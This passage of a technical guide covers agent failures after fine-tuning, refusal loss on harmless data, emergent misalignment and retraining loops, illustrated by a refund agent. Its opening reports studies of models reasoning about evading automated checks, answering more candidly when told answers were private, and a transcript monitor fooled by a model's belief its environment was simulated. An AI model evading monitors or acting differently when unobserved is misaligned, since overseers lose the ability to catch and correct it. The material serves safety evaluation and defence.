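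The evidence on concealment is weaker. Anthropic states that Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, but it describes no search aimed specifically at concealment. It did test whether Mythos 5 answered questions candidly, and the model acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and 27% when told that the answer would be private. Wijk and colleagues ran separate scans for attempts to deceive people and to evade security checks. They found frequent reasoning about evading automated checks but little about evading people, and they caution that the scans could have missed stronger cases.

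Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, would have caught the incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it judged from Mythos 5's written reasoning that the environment was simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. But for the internal research model, the monitor relied on the written reasoning and would probably have missed the incident if the model had not mentioned the harm. Investigators can therefore run a monitor on each transcript twice, with and without the reasoning, and have a person review the cases where the verdicts differ.

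## How fine-tuning changes task errors

In both of Anthropic's product incidents, the faults were in the servers or the harness, and the models' weights stayed the same. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, and the failure pattern can change a great deal even if the success rate goes up. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a small model on past refund tickets and tests the old and new versions on the same 100 requests:

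| Result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed tool call | 40 | 0 |
| Payment to the wrong account | 12 | 20 |
| Refund paid to a customer who wanted an exchange | 0 | 6 |
| Correct | 48 | 74 |

Fine-tuning removed the malformed calls, because every training ticket contains a well-formed one.

Fine-tuning also exposed wrong payments by removing the malformed calls that had ended some runs early. Before training, these calls ended 40 of the 100 runs before any payment, and 12 of the other 60 (20%) paid the wrong account. After training, all 100 runs reached the payment step, and 20 (again 20%) paid the wrong account. The number of wrong payments rose because more runs reached that step; the model was no worse at choosing accounts.

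Fine-tuning introduced the six unwanted refunds. All the training tickets ended in a refund, so the model learned to refund customers who had asked for something else. Fine-tuning can create errors by narrowing a model's behaviour in this way, or by overwriting a skill it had before.

A simple product helps to separate exposure from creation:

share of all runs with an error = share of runs that reach the step × error rate at that step

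Fine-tuning can make an error more common by getting the agent to the step where it can occur more often (exposure), or by making the error more likely at that step (creation). An error can also seem to vanish because the agent rarely reaches that step. *ToolWeaver* (2026) labelled only the first error in each run. In its most complex tasks, wrong parameters made up 4.9% of errors, because the model rarely got past choosing a tool.

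### The Arabic tool-calling study

In *From Language to Action in Arabic*, Nacar, Alquffari and colleagues (2026) reported how a model failed before and after fine-tuning. They trained the 270-million-parameter model on 41,104 examples to turn Arabic requests into tool calls, then tested it on 5,079 others. The examples covered five dialect groups and subjects such as travel, weather and government services.

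Much of the work went into repairing the data. When each example listed every available tool, a typical prompt had about 4,900 tokens. The training software accepted only 2,048, so it cut off the correct answer and the model never learned from it. The researchers reduced the list to five tools per example.

In the table, a parse failure is an output that software cannot read as a tool call. The last two columns divide each figure by the share of outputs that parsed, which was 19.3% before training and 99.24% after.

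| Result | All outputs, before | All outputs, after | Parsed outputs, before | Parsed outputs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse failure | 80.7% | 0.76% | – | – |
| Invented tool call | 0.04% | 24.7% | 0.2% | 25% |
| Wrong function | 3.3% | 23.6% | 17% | 24% |
| Argument error | 5.4% | 20.2% | 28% | 20% |
| Correct | 0.3% | 20.3% | 1.6% | 20% |
| Not accounted for | 10.3% | 10.4% | 53% | 11% |

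The number of argument errors nearly quadrupled after fine-tuning because the model named the right function more often. An argument error can occur only when the model has named the right function, which it did in 5.7% of outputs before training and 40.5% after. The model also got better at arguments, as the share of those outputs with wrong arguments fell from 95% to 50%.

The change in wrong-function errors is harder to interpret because its direction depends on how outputs missing from the published categories are counted. Wrong functions rose from 17% to 24% of parsed outputs, which suggests that training created some of these errors. However, the published categories add up to only about 90% in each column, and the missing 10% makes up more than half of the outputs that parsed before training. If the missing outputs were responses to requests that needed no tool, they should be excluded,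 and the share of wrong functions then falls from 37% before training to 27% after.

Invented tool calls increased both in number and as a share of parsed outputs, from about two in 980 before training to about 1,250 in 5,040 afterwards. Training seems to have caused new errors of this kind, although the few requests that parsed before training may have been easy ones. For that to explain the whole increase, the untrained model would have had to invent a tool in about 31% of its unparsed outputs, compared with 0.2% of its parsed ones. The paper does not compare the two versions on only the 980 requests that parsed before training, which would help to settle this.

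Nacar and colleagues also do not define "tool hallucination", so it is unclear what the model invented. They report that the trained model abstained correctly on every request that needed no tool, so the invented calls must have come from requests that did need one. Perfect abstention is also weak evidence about the untrained model, which could hardly produce a valid call.

The researchers then trained another version to write out its reasoning before each call, adding more training examples in which the right response was to call no tool. On a sample of 240 requests, it named the right function 99.2% of the time and invented no tools. They describe this result as exploratory, and the sample differs too much from the main test to compare the two directly. Strict format checks also classified many of this version's outputs as parse failures because the reasoning came before the call. An operator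 who forgot to update the harness would therefore see parse failures return, even though the model was working as intended.

### Evidence from larger models

Larger models start with a different pattern of failures than a model this small. In *Teaching a Language Model to Speak the Language of Tools*, Emanuilov (2025) fine-tuned Bulgarian models of three sizes on 10,035 conversations and tested them on 120 cases. Accuracy rose by 28.75 percentage points for the 2.6-billion-parameter model, 8.34 points for the 9-billion-parameter model and 0.83 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. None of the models produced malformed calls, even before training, so the gains did not come from fixing parse failures.

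The smallest model instead never called a tool, so it missed all 60 cases that required a call and got the other 60 right. Training cut the missed calls to 12. However, based on the published scores, its accuracy on the 20 general questions that needed no tool, although tools were available, appears to have fallen from 100% to about 78%. That is only four or five errors, and the model could not have made unnecessary calls before training because it never called tools. The 9-billion-parameter model went from 14 unnecessary calls before training to none afterwards, so the same training data can add a failure mode to one model and remove it from another.

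Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 travel-booking tasks that need several linked tool calls. Some of the researchers are at Amazon, but the test used a benchmark, not a live service. They compared two kinds of fine-tuning: supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own attempts and training makes the better ones more probable.

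| Measure | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed before the first failure | 34.4% | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Calls to the wrong function | 15.0% | 15.3% | 14.8% |
| Runs that stopped after a wrong function | 12.9% | 28.3% | 16.6% |
| Steps completed, attraction tasks | 49.8% | 57.9% | 60.7% |
| Steps completed, tasks across several services | 27.6% | 21.9% | 25.9% |

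After supervised training, the model called the wrong function about as often as before, but far more runs stopped at that error. The paper doesn't make clear what the stopping figures are shares of. One possible reason for the increase is that the training examples were all correct sequences, so the model never saw how to recover from a mistake. The refund shop would create the same gap if it trained only on tickets that went smoothly. Overall performance declined slightly, with a gain on attraction tasks and a loss on tasks that combine services, which is the pattern narrowing would produce.

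Reinforcement learning can create errors too. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on tool use. The model's task score rose steadily, but so did its tendency to invent tool use when no suitable tool was available.

Parse failures nearly disappeared in the Arabic study, but larger models usually write valid calls already, so this result is a poor guide to them. Exposure can happen in models of any size because it depends only on which errors come first. Creation also occurs in models 25 to 30 times larger, but these studies do not show how often it would occur in the strongest current models, which are probably much larger still.

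### Agents trained on cooperative users

The narrowing caused by fine-tuning may stay hidden until the mix of tasks changes. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three small models on 1,308 successful booking dialogues between GPT-4.1-mini and a simulated user who was always helpful. The models' success rate with helpful users rose above 90%, from below 4% in most cases.

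The researchers then made the simulated users less helpful. Some asked for services the agent could not provide, such as a window seat when the booking tool had no seat option. Others sent very short or unfinished messages. The appendix gives counts of two kinds of error per dialogue: repeated calls to look up the same tool documentation, and calls with parameter names that do not exist.

| Fine-tuned model | Repeated calls, helpful users | Repeated calls, unavailable services | Invented parameters, helpful users | Invented parameters, incomplete messages |
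|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 1.46 | 0.48 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.07 | 1.86 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02 | 1.09 | 0.32 | 0.84 |

The data from Shim and colleagues do not support their claim that these errors are more common in fine-tuned models than in models without fine-tuning. The untuned models in the comparison are different models, mostly much larger, and most of them invented more parameters than the tuned ones. The table shows that one fine-tuned agent can have very different failure patterns with different users. A shop that tested its agent only on polite, complete requests would miss most of these errors.

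More varied training data raised the tuned Qwen 3B model's success rate, even with helpful users. When trained only on dialogues with helpful users, the model succeeded in 91.6% of dialogues with helpful users, 61.2% of those with unavailable services and 73.0% of those with incomplete messages. Replacing 60% of the training dialogues with difficult ones, while keeping the total at 1,308, raised these rates to 93.5%, 85.7% and 78.4%.

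### Forgetting

Fine-tuning can overwrite skills an agent already had, such as a refund agent's ability to handle address changes. Researchers call this forgetting, or catastrophic forgetting if the loss is severe.

Several studies find that supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science and tool use. When versions were equally good at the new task, those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same in models with up to 8 billion parameters.

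Shenfeld and colleagues explain this by how far training moves the model from its starting point. If π₀(y|x) is the probability of output y for request x before training, and π(y|x) is the probability afterwards, the distance for one request is:

KL = Σ π₀(y|x) × log [π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)]

The researchers sum over all possible outputs and average the result over requests from the new task. In their language-model experiments, this distance accounted for about 71% of the variation in forgetting. There are many ways to word a correct refund reply. Reinforcement learning strengthens correct replies that the model already tends to write, so the distance stays small. Supervised training pulls the model towards the staff's wording, which may be quite unlike its own.

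This suggests that the training examples matter more than the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues did supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning, and the resulting model forgot no more than the one that produced the outputs. Chen and colleagues greatly reduced forgetting by having the model write new examples before each pass through the data. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) provides similar evidence from models with 12 to 14 billion parameters. Examples written by a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model.

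Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that earlier studies exaggerated how much models forget during fine-tuning because they used aggressive training settings. On a tool-use task with a 7-billion-parameter model, they reduced the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples per update. The model scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. The tool-use test has 97 cases, so 1.03 points is one case. They also repeated, with different settings, the experiment in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting. Supervised training then matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no loss on other tasks.

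Gentle settings did not close the gap in forgetting on every task. On bar exam questions, the best supervised version gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on other abilities, while a method that trains on the model's own outputs gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Supervised training tends to cause more forgetting at commonly used settings, but much of the difference is avoidable, and on some tasks all of it is.

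Reinforcement learning also forgets, as Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, found in models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They record the best success rate the model has reached on each task so far, and split the overall change into two parts:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

Attained gain is the average rise from each task's starting success rate to its best rate so far, and unrecovered loss is the average fall from that best rate to the current one. In one coding experiment, a fresh model was trained on the successful outputs of a reinforcement learning run in their original order. The attained gain was 41.8 points and the unrecovered loss was 12.4 points, so the average success rate rose by 29.4 points. An operator who followed only the average would see steady progress and miss the loss. Shuffling the same outputs cut the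 loss to 4.3 points.

A live training run cannot shuffle in outputs it hasn't produced yet, but it can mix in earlier successful outputs, which also reduced forgetting. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from mixing in some of the model's original training data. For the refund agent, that would mean including address changes, complaints and ordinary conversation alongside the refund tickets.

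Whether an operator notices forgetting depends on the test. Joshi and colleagues found most of the loss in tasks where the model writes its own output, such as code, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests changed much less. Emanuilov found almost no forgetting, but used only four multiple-choice tests, so the models may have become worse at writing their own output. An agent writes every tool call and every reply, so the shop should test for forgetting on complete tasks outside refunds.

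## How fine-tuning on harmless data affects safety

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's ability to refuse harmful requests. Suppose someone asks the refund agent to send the refund for a neighbour's order to their own account. The agent should decline, but in all of the shop's training tickets, staff do what the customer asked, so every example opens with a tool call or a helpful reply. Training makes such openings more likely for other requests too. Since each token depends on the ones before it, a reply that opens by looking up the neighbour's order is more likely to end with a payment.

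### Web and code agents before and after training

In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in agents. They trained three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on harmless examples of web navigation and, separately, of code generation. They also trained two closed models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on the code examples. They then gave the agents ordinary tasks and harmful ones, such as illegal file sharing. Each cell shows the result before and after training:

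| Model and training data | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 5% → 17% | 27% → 54% | 3% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 72% → 72% | 43% → 66% | 15% → 3% |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 23% → 73% | 63% → 72% | 14% → 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 70% → 85% | 58% → 86% | 6% → 3% |
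| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Every agent completed more harmful tasks after training, but a drop in refusals does not explain all of the increase. On web tasks, GLM and Qwen refused slightly more often than before. Before training, Qwen completed 9 of the 63 harmful web tasks and refused 2. It neither completed nor refused the other 52, probably because it could hardly use the websites. After training, it completed 36 and refused 8. Qwen had seemed safer before training partly because it was incompetent, so this is another case of exposure.

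Llama's results fit better with the idea that fine-tuning made the model less likely to refuse. It refused 5 harmful web tasks after fine-tuning, down from 20, and in the code tests it completed more harmful tasks without getting better at ordinary ones. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain, because the paper reports two different web results for the same fine-tuned Llama. In one, it completes 39 harmful tasks and refuses 5, and in the other it completes 48 and refuses none.

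### The first words of the reply

Before training, all of Llama's refusals on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot", and 86% of those on the code tasks began with "I can't". After training, the model gave high probabilities to opening words that start carrying out the task.

To test whether the first words of a reply matter, Hahm and colleagues made the trained Llama begin every reply with "I can't". It then refused every harmful web task, but its refusals of harmful code tasks rose only from 2.6% to 11.1%, so the first words affect refusal much less on code tasks. Its success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 22.4% to 10.3% on web tasks and from 84.3% to 46.8% on code tasks.

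The proposed fix, Prefix Injection Guard (PING), searches for a better sentence to open the agent's replies. A language model proposes five sentences, and software scores each by adding the agent's refusal rate on harmful tasks to its success rate on ordinary ones. The best sentences guide the next round of proposals. After 20 rounds, the harness puts the highest-scoring sentence at the start of every reply. Closed models don't allow this, so for them the harness adds the sentence to the end of the user's prompt.

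PING raised the refusal rate for harmful tasks by an average of 68.3 percentage points on web tasks and 44.6 points on code tasks. Success on ordinary tasks fell by 1.8% on average and by at most 5%. The protection is incomplete. With PING, the fine-tuned Llama refused only 35.6% of harmful code tasks, and 39.1% when a separate safety classifier also checked the requests.

### What the model still recognises

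A model that refuses less may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and comply anyway. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model. They then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions and measured the separation:

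d′ = (mean score for harmful requests − mean score for harmless requests) / pooled standard deviation

At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept 97% to 113% of the original separation, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, models whose refusals had weakened kept a median of 38%, compared with 87% for the others.

This suggests that a repair should restore the link between recognising harm and refusing, without needing to reteach the model what is harmful. The probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. But Hahm and colleagues raised their trained Llama agent's refusals on the web from 0% to 95.9% by shifting its activations along a similar direction, though this also made it refuse ordinary tasks.

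Cao and colleagues count refusals as weakened if compliance with harmful requests rises by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions. Training on general instructions and answers usually weakened refusals, while training on mathematics problems or medical exam questions mostly did not. In one model, however, training on mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points.

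Other effects of fine-tuning are just as hard to predict from the data alone. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) found that refusals fell in 15 of 16 fine-tuning runs on harmless data. After training on code, the drop ranged from 0.3 points in one model to 64.5 in another. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that, among medical models, one family became safer after specialist training and several became less safe. A shop that fine-tunes a model on refund tickets therefore has to test its own model.

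### How far a safety score can move

A single test of one model can give a misleading result. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on two general instruction sets of equal size. They varied details that many teams would consider unimportant: the random seed for training, the number of passes through the data, the sampling temperature and the choice of dataset. They also repeated the test on unchanged models. Each test contained 440 harmful requests, and the score was the share that the model fulfilled.

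Fine-tuning raised the score of both open models in every setting, but by varying amounts. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, though some of the difference was due to randomness in the answers. A higher temperature raised Llama's average score and had no clear effect on Mistral's. One fine-tuned model refused an insulting request in one run and fulfilled it in another.

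Suppose the shop trains its agent twice, changing the ticket format in between, and the two versions score 73% and 82%. It will probably attribute the gap to the new format, though the seed alone could produce it. Cao and colleagues found gaps of up to 26 points between seeds for the same model and data. The shop should therefore test the exact weights it will deploy, sample several answers to each request, and test again after every retraining, even if the tickets haven't changed. To judge a training method, it needs results from several training runs.

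The automatic judge can also distort the safety score. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026), most of the fine-tuned models became less safe during the first two passes through the training data and then recovered. Some had learned to answer in single letters or words, and did so for harmful requests too. The judge labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe.

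In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small multilingual model on harmless instructions. A safety classifier then flagged 17.9% of the model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before the training. Three outside readers confirmed a rise, but only about 40% to 75% as large. The Korean rise persisted when the researchers removed Korean from the training data. They detected no change in English, so a team that tests only in English could miss the problem.

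The harness can also have a large effect on safety. According to *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-5.2 without any fine-tuning complied with 2% of harmful requests on its own and 72% inside one scientific harness. Tests of whether fine-tuning weakens refusals therefore have to use the same harness before and after training.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on a narrow set of flawed examples makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model then gave some violent or hostile answers to questions that weren't about programming.

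| | Loss of refusals | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Typical training data | Harmless completed tasks | Insecure code, wrong medical advice |
| Where the harm starts | The user asks for it | The model introduces it |
| Refund example | The agent pays out a neighbour's refund on request | After training on tickets in which staff lied, the agent gives dangerous advice about a broken kettle |
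| Suitable test | Harmful requests | Ordinary questions on other subjects |

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for this distinction in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers. The comparison models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour.

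The line between harmless and harmful training data is less clear for agents. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on harmless tool-use runs raised the rate at which it leaked information in test scenarios from 4.6% to 15.5%.

The rate of emergent misalignment depends on the model and the test. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley and colleagues found a rate of 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. In their own tests with insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with model size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so the two results may be compatible.

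Domingues and colleagues measure each change as a share of the room left for things to get worse:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

Δ is 0.5 if the rate of deceptive answers rises from 50% to 75%. Averaged over eight kinds of bad behaviour, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. The Qwen result may not mean that newer models are safe, because the training method left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged. Each combination also had only one training run.

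Researchers still disagree about why training on flawed examples causes broad misalignment. One explanation is that the model already contains a pattern of activity corresponding to a badly behaved character, and the flawed examples strengthen it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that blocking this pattern throughout training reduced broad misalignment to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the pattern to a model that had not been trained on the flawed examples produced misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's behaviour on a question after the flawed training from its activations beforehand.

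The simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the task before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected training runs, stopping early avoided detectable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the new skill. Some misalignment may remain, because "detectable" here means a statistically significant difference. For GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3% of its original value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Domingues and colleagues also cite evidence that some remedies only hide the problem, so that a model passes standard tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

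### Keeping refusals during training

Several methods can preserve or restore refusals after fine-tuning on harmless data. The easiest is to include refusals in the data. Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies of 47 refusals written by the original model. This reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers more than SafeGrad, which adjusts each training update to protect refusals and had cut the rise from 12.7 points to 4.4. However, adding refusals also made the model decline more harmless requests. Fraser and colleagues found much less harm when a model trained on its own answers, which fits the earlier results on forgetting.

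Seth and colleagues compared repairs on the same damaged models. Training on code had cut one small Llama's refusal rate from 78% to 14%. A patch to the finished weights, which takes seconds, raised it to 68%. Repeating the training with SafeGrad gave 89%, and further training against harmful content gave 99%. Each result comes from a single run, and a model that refused everything would score 100%. Another repair reduced a model's score on a mathematics test to zero.

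Safety training can also survive later training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied legitimate requests that carry risks, such as deleting files to free up disk space. Plaut trained four models to act safely and then to be helpful, and calculated how much of the gain in safety remained:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

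The average was 84%. This is encouraging for the refund agent, since many of its risks come from ordinary requests with missing details. But safer agents were consistently less helpful. The study tested models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using simulated tools.

Results on small open models may not apply to models that a company fine-tunes through a provider's service. Fraser and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after they fine-tuned it through OpenAI's service, where the training log showed a safety evaluation. In Hahm and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning lowered the same model's refusal rate by only three points, but lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's by 17. Emergent misalignment in GPT-4o shows that a provider's checks do not stop every problem. All three models are now several generations old, so a company has to test the models its provider offers today.

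### Signals in deployment

None of these studies measured refusals in live traffic, where harmful requests are rare. Suppose one in 2,000 refund requests should be refused, and fine-tuning lowers the agent's refusal rate on them from 90% to 60%. The overall success rate would fall by only 0.015 percentage points. The shop would need about 32 harmful requests for each version of the agent to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Collecting them would take 640 days per version at 100 refund requests a day.

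After every change to the weights, the shop can instead send harmful requests to a copy of the deployed agent that has a simulated payment tool. The requests should be drawn from the shop's own business and cover every language its customers use. Seth and colleagues describe a loan assistant whose refusals on general safety tests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5% after training. On requests that violated fair-lending rules, refusals fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 67% to 96%. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 24 requests, so the assistant may have refused just two fewer requests after training, but it was clearly unsafe on these requests even before.

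If the shop runs an open model, it can also record the probability that the model assigns to opening each reply with a refusal. This would show a fall from 0.99 to 0.70 even while most replies were still refusals. A steady refusal rate doesn't guarantee that the model is as safe as before. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained search agents on harmless questions and found a loss of safety that ordinary refusal scores did not reveal. Adding a penalty during training restored safety.

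Live traffic can still provide some evidence. A classifier that reads only the customer's request can flag suspicious ones, and the shop can track how many of these end in a payment. The agent's new writing style can't affect this classifier. Nikkumbh and colleagues used a classifier that judged the answers instead, and the share of Korean answers to harmless prompts that it flagged rose by 5.5 points after training. The payment tool can also reject any refund for an order that belongs to someone else. If these rejections rise after an update while the mix of requests stays the same, the agent is probably attempting payments it used to refuse. Complaints are a poor signal because the person who made the harmful request got what they wanted, and the neighbour may not notice for weeks.

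## Using diagnoses to repair and retrain the agent

Many agent failures can be repaired without changing the model. For example, if an agent refunds orders that belong to someone other than the requester, the payment tool can be changed to reject those refunds. A good diagnosis shows where the repair belongs.

### Choosing a repair

Suppose the shop has traced version B's wrong payments to the step where the agent picks an account. That step can go wrong for several reasons:

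| What the diagnosis shows | Repair |
|---|---|
| The lookup tool doesn't mark the current account | Tool definition: add a field that identifies it |
| The harness cuts off part of the lookup result | Harness: pass on the complete result |
| Nothing tells the model which account to use | Prompt: add the rule |
| The model knows the rule but sometimes ignores it | Harness: compare the account with the customer record before paying |
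| The agent can pay any account it names | Permission: limit the payment tool to the customer's current account |
| The model misreads clear results in many different cases | Training data: add correct examples |

Checks and permissions apply to every run, whereas a prompt or further training only makes the right action more likely. Suppose training cuts the error rate for customers with two accounts from 50% to 5%. If these customers make 14% of refund requests, the shop still sends 70 of every 10,000 refunds to the wrong account. A check against the customer record stops all 70 before any money moves, provided the record is right. The agent then has to try again or pass the case to staff, because the customer still has no refund.

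Fine-tuning is the wrong repair when the fault is outside the model. If the harness cuts off the second account, training can only teach the model to guess. Meng and colleagues found that a benchmark's test environment was missing software packages, and the right fix was to install them rather than improve the model. Fine-tuning is also a poor way to teach facts that change, such as the refund limit, because the shop can edit a policy document in a minute but would have to retrain and retest the model. It makes more sense when the model has the information it needs and a clear prompt but keeps making the same mistake.

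### Turning a failure into a regression test

A regression test reruns a task that once failed, to check that the repair works and that later changes don't undo it. For the kettle refund, the shop would store the customer's message, the customer record as it was that day, simulated versions of the tools, and the condition that the final state must meet. The test shouldn't require particular wording or a particular order of steps, since an agent may complete the task correctly in another way.

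If the old agent never fails the test, the test doesn't reproduce the fault. If it fails only sometimes, one pass after the repair is weak evidence that the repair worked, because the old agent could have passed too. An old agent that chose the wrong account half the time would have a 50% chance of passing once and a 3% chance of passing five times in a row. If it failed only 20% of the time, the shop would need 14 passes in a row before the old agent's chance of doing the same fell below 5%.

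The shop also needs to test similar cases where a different action is right. For example, an agent that has learned to pay the newest account will pay the wrong one if the customer has since closed it. The test cases have to stay out of the training data, because a model can pass by memorising the answers.

### One retraining loop, step by step

In *Pioneer Agent*, Atreja, White and colleagues (2026) describe a system, built by their employer Fastino Labs, that automates this work. It uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to diagnose and retrain small models that each do one narrow job, such as classifying requests or solving mathematics problems. Most of these models don't call tools, so the results are evidence about retraining rather than about agents that work over many steps.

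For a model already in use, the loop works like this:

1. **Collect:** The system reads a log of the model's answers. Each entry has a pass or fail verdict, a corrected answer and the judge's reasons. The judge can be a program or a language model, and a human verdict overrides either.
2. **Sort:** It groups the failures and labels each group "fixable" by training or "external". External causes include badly designed prompts, mismatched data formats and requests that are truly ambiguous.
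3. **Probe:** For each fixable group, it writes new inputs meant to trigger the failure and tries them on the deployed model. If long inputs seem to be the problem, it lengthens inputs that worked until the model fails.
4. **Build the data:** It aims for 40–60% correct examples (mainly corrected failures), 25–35% hard negatives and 10–20% replay data from the model's earlier training set.
5. **Retrain:** It starts again from the original base model, so the new model's behaviour depends on the current dataset and not on a series of earlier updates.
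6. **Accept or reject:** By default, the new model must score at least 96% on the failures and get no more than two previously correct cases wrong. It must also pass the evaluation set from the previous round. Otherwise the system keeps working or returns to the best earlier version.

A hard negative is an input that resembles a failure but has a different correct answer. For example, a corrected failure might show a customer with two open accounts and a refund paid to the newer one. The matching hard negative would show the newer account closed and the refund paid to the older one. The system creates one hard negative for each difficult case so that the model learns when a rule stops applying.

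A model could pass the acceptance test partly by memorising the logged failures, because the paper describes the evaluation set as all of those failures and the main training examples as corrected versions of them. The limit of two regressions would also be hard to apply to an agent whose output varies. With a regression set of 300 cases, an unchanged agent that passes each case 99% of the time would exceed the limit in 58% of attempts. Because the system rechecks only the previous round's evaluation set, a fault it fixed three rounds ago could return unnoticed if the regression set doesn't cover it.

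### What Pioneer Agent fixed

Atreja and colleagues tested the loop on synthetic logs with separate test cases. They added data in three stages, in which 15%, 25% and then 40% was "poisonous", meaning that it would teach the model something wrong. Examples include questions with false premises and flipped labels. The comparison method, naive retraining, used all the data, including some of the model's own wrong answers, and always deployed the result. These are the accuracies on five of the seven tasks:

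| Task and model | Pioneer, clean data | Pioneer, best version | Naive, clean data | Naive, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 75.9% | 81.2% | 71.6% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 27.8% | 34.8% | 19.8% | 14.5% |
| Science questions, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.2% | 78.4% | 52.9% | 55.8% |
| Trivia, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.5% | 76.1% | 34.0% | 33.1% |
| Code, Qwen3 8B | 89.0% | 90.3% | 74.4% | 72.5% |

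The largest gaps mostly existed before any poisoned data arrived, although Atreja and colleagues attribute them to that data. On trivia, Pioneer Agent led naive retraining by 39.5 points after training on clean data and by 43.0 at the end. Naive retraining even improved slightly on the science questions. Pioneer Agent's scores also can't fall from one stage to the next, because the system keeps the old version whenever a new one does worse.

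In a fairer comparison, every method received correct labels for the same mathematics problems. Pioneer Agent scored 72.2%, training on clean data alone scored 71.2%, and training on everything scored 64.4%. Pioneer Agent's one-point lead over clean data amounts to about six of the 572 test cases and could easily be chance. Most of the benefit in this test came from leaving out bad examples.

In two further cases, the researchers ran public benchmark data through Fastino's platform to imitate a deployment. In the first, accuracy at classifying requests rose from 84.9% to 99.3%. A second round of training lowered it to 98.5%, so the system went back to the version from the first round. In the second case, the F1 score for finding names in text rose from 0.345 to 0.810.

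### Errors that more data did not fix

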